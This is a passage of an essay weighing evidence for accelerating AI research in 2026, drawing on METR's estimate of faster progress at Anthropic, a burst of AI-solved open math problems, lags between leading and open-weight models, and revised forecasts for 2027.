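METR also looked for self-improvement directly. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

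The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

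Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace for a year, which put its models nearly a year ahead of the old trend. That jump is small by historical standards, but its cause makes it more important. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. It is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation, although factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

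METR (2026) had already tried to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. But code is only part of research. In one standard economic model, if coding used to be half of the work and the other half hasn't changed, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This assumes that each line of new code is as useful as a line of old code, but AI may write more lines to do the same thing.

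Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could also be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. That jump might only mean that Anthropic had trained a larger model. But METR also saw models that Anthropic hadn't released, and the faster pace continues when those are included.

This is the best evidence so far for the feedback that Good and Yudkowsky described. AI is contributing to AI research, and the research is going faster. It is still far from an intelligence explosion, and the public can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. We also don't know how well the estimate applies to work without clear right answers, which includes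 much of the work in companies and laboratories.

### A burst of results in mathematics

The most sudden progress has been in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for one year was four.

By AI Impacts' measure, producing more than 34 years of results in half a year would be a jump of over 33 years. An older estimate, from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gives a similar answer. It put the half-life of notable conjectures at about 100 years, meaning that half remained unproved after a century. At that rate, mathematicians would need about 56 years to resolve 32 problems out of 100.

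However, this is a jump in results, and ability may have risen much more smoothly. A list of open problems leaves out the easier ones because people have already solved them. Suppose people can solve problems up to a difficulty of 100, and an AI improves from 50 by 10 points a year. It will solve nothing on the list for five years, then may solve dozens in the sixth if many open problems lie just above 100.

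AI had been improving for some time before its recent burst of progress. A few years ago, people mocked language models for failing at multiplication, but in mid-2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. This fits the quick jumps that Kurzweil expected in one skill after another.

A huge increase in spending per problem doesn't explain the burst of 372 results on open problems that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on about 9 percent. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The paper very roughly estimates that each result cost $100 to $1,000. In August, OpenAI had solved or made substantial progress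 on ten problems for about $2,000, or about $200 each. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of the October results came from one AI agent working from one prompt.

The solutions also drew on earlier human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says two of OpenAI's solutions, to very different problems, used a trick from his research. He had adapted it from another branch of mathematics, and a colleague had extended it. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says they stunned him. The solutions are a good example of accumulation, because the AI found new uses for a technique people had developed over several papers.

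More than one group was involved. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two old conjectures, one of them 153 years old, that individuals announced to be false on July 23 and July 30, followed by OpenAI's ten results on August 1. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Even if one team had found the missing ingredient of mathematical ability, a rival reached a similar level within months.

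### Whether one developer can keep a breakthrough to itself

The time rivals take to catch up is a useful measure because it mostly avoids Lewis's objection. We only need to know which model is better and when a rival reached the same level, not how much better one model is than another.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), used benchmark scores to compare the best public models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. He calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar gap in April, when it said its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The lag can be longer for particular skills, such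 as cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with a new method to reason at length before it answers, and kept the details secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, and published its method. OpenAI had found something important, but within a few months it was no longer the only company with a strong model of this kind.

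This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly on the kind of ideas behind current AI. It is weaker evidence that many teams are making discoveries independently, because a rival can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is much easier than finding the method that produced them. But copying requires access to the stronger model, so a company that used a breakthrough only internally could stay ahead for longer.

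A leading company's real lead is also longer than its public one. If the company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, a rival that is three months behind the public model is seven months behind the company. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, those seven months bring as much progress as fourteen did before. So a lead that stays constant in months can become a bigger advantage, as in the growth model with a high exponent. Three months would also be plenty of time for a hard takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2008.

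### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described a takeoff driven by automated research, moved its forecasts sharply earlier on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

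Their main reason is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If that continues, better AI will speed up the research further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar forecast from Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

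A skeptic can accept METR's estimate and still doubt the date. If five years of work remained at the old pace, it would take about 2.6 years at 1.9 times that pace and end in mid-2029. Finishing by the end of 2027 would require an average pace more than four times the old one. The forecast therefore depends on a further speed-up that nobody has measured yet, or on less than five years of work remaining at the old pace.

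The new forecasts also rely heavily on one company's data, most of which the public can't see. METR's lowest figure, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration. The tasks in the index have clear answers, while a researcher also has to choose which questions are worth asking. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Since one report changed careful forecasters' estimates this much, another could reverse the change.

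Still, the skeptic's own calculation ends in 2029, and even METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, would move the end of those five years up to mid-2030. METR's evidence is a good reason to expect strong AI sooner than people did a year ago, but a weaker reason to settle on 2027.

### Changes that wouldn't show in advance

Nearly all of this evidence is about language models and systems built around them, so it can't show whether someone will find a different method. If Byrnes is right that there is a learning algorithm nobody in AI has found yet, measures of language models wouldn't reveal it in advance. The trend in chemical explosives gave no warning of the atomic bomb. Physicists did get a warning in 1938 and 1939, from the discovery of nuclear fission in a laboratory. A similar warning of Byrnes's algorithm would be a small experimental model that learned a wide range of skills from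 about as much experience as a child has.

The evidence is also limited because people still do a large part of AI research. That part can hide how fast the rest has become. Suppose AI does some share of the work almost instantly, and people do the remainder at their usual speed:

| Share of the work done by AI | Research goes at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 10 times as fast |
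| 99% | 100 times as fast |

Raising the automated share of research from 50 to 90 percent makes research five times faster, and the last few percent matter even more. Progress could therefore speed up only modestly for years, then very quickly once AI takes over the last tasks that need a person. Or it could run into limits on chips and experiments, which the table leaves out. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, signed a joint statement saying that the leading developers think automated AI research may be near, but that nobody can easily say how much faster progress would then become. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted the statement in a newsletter.
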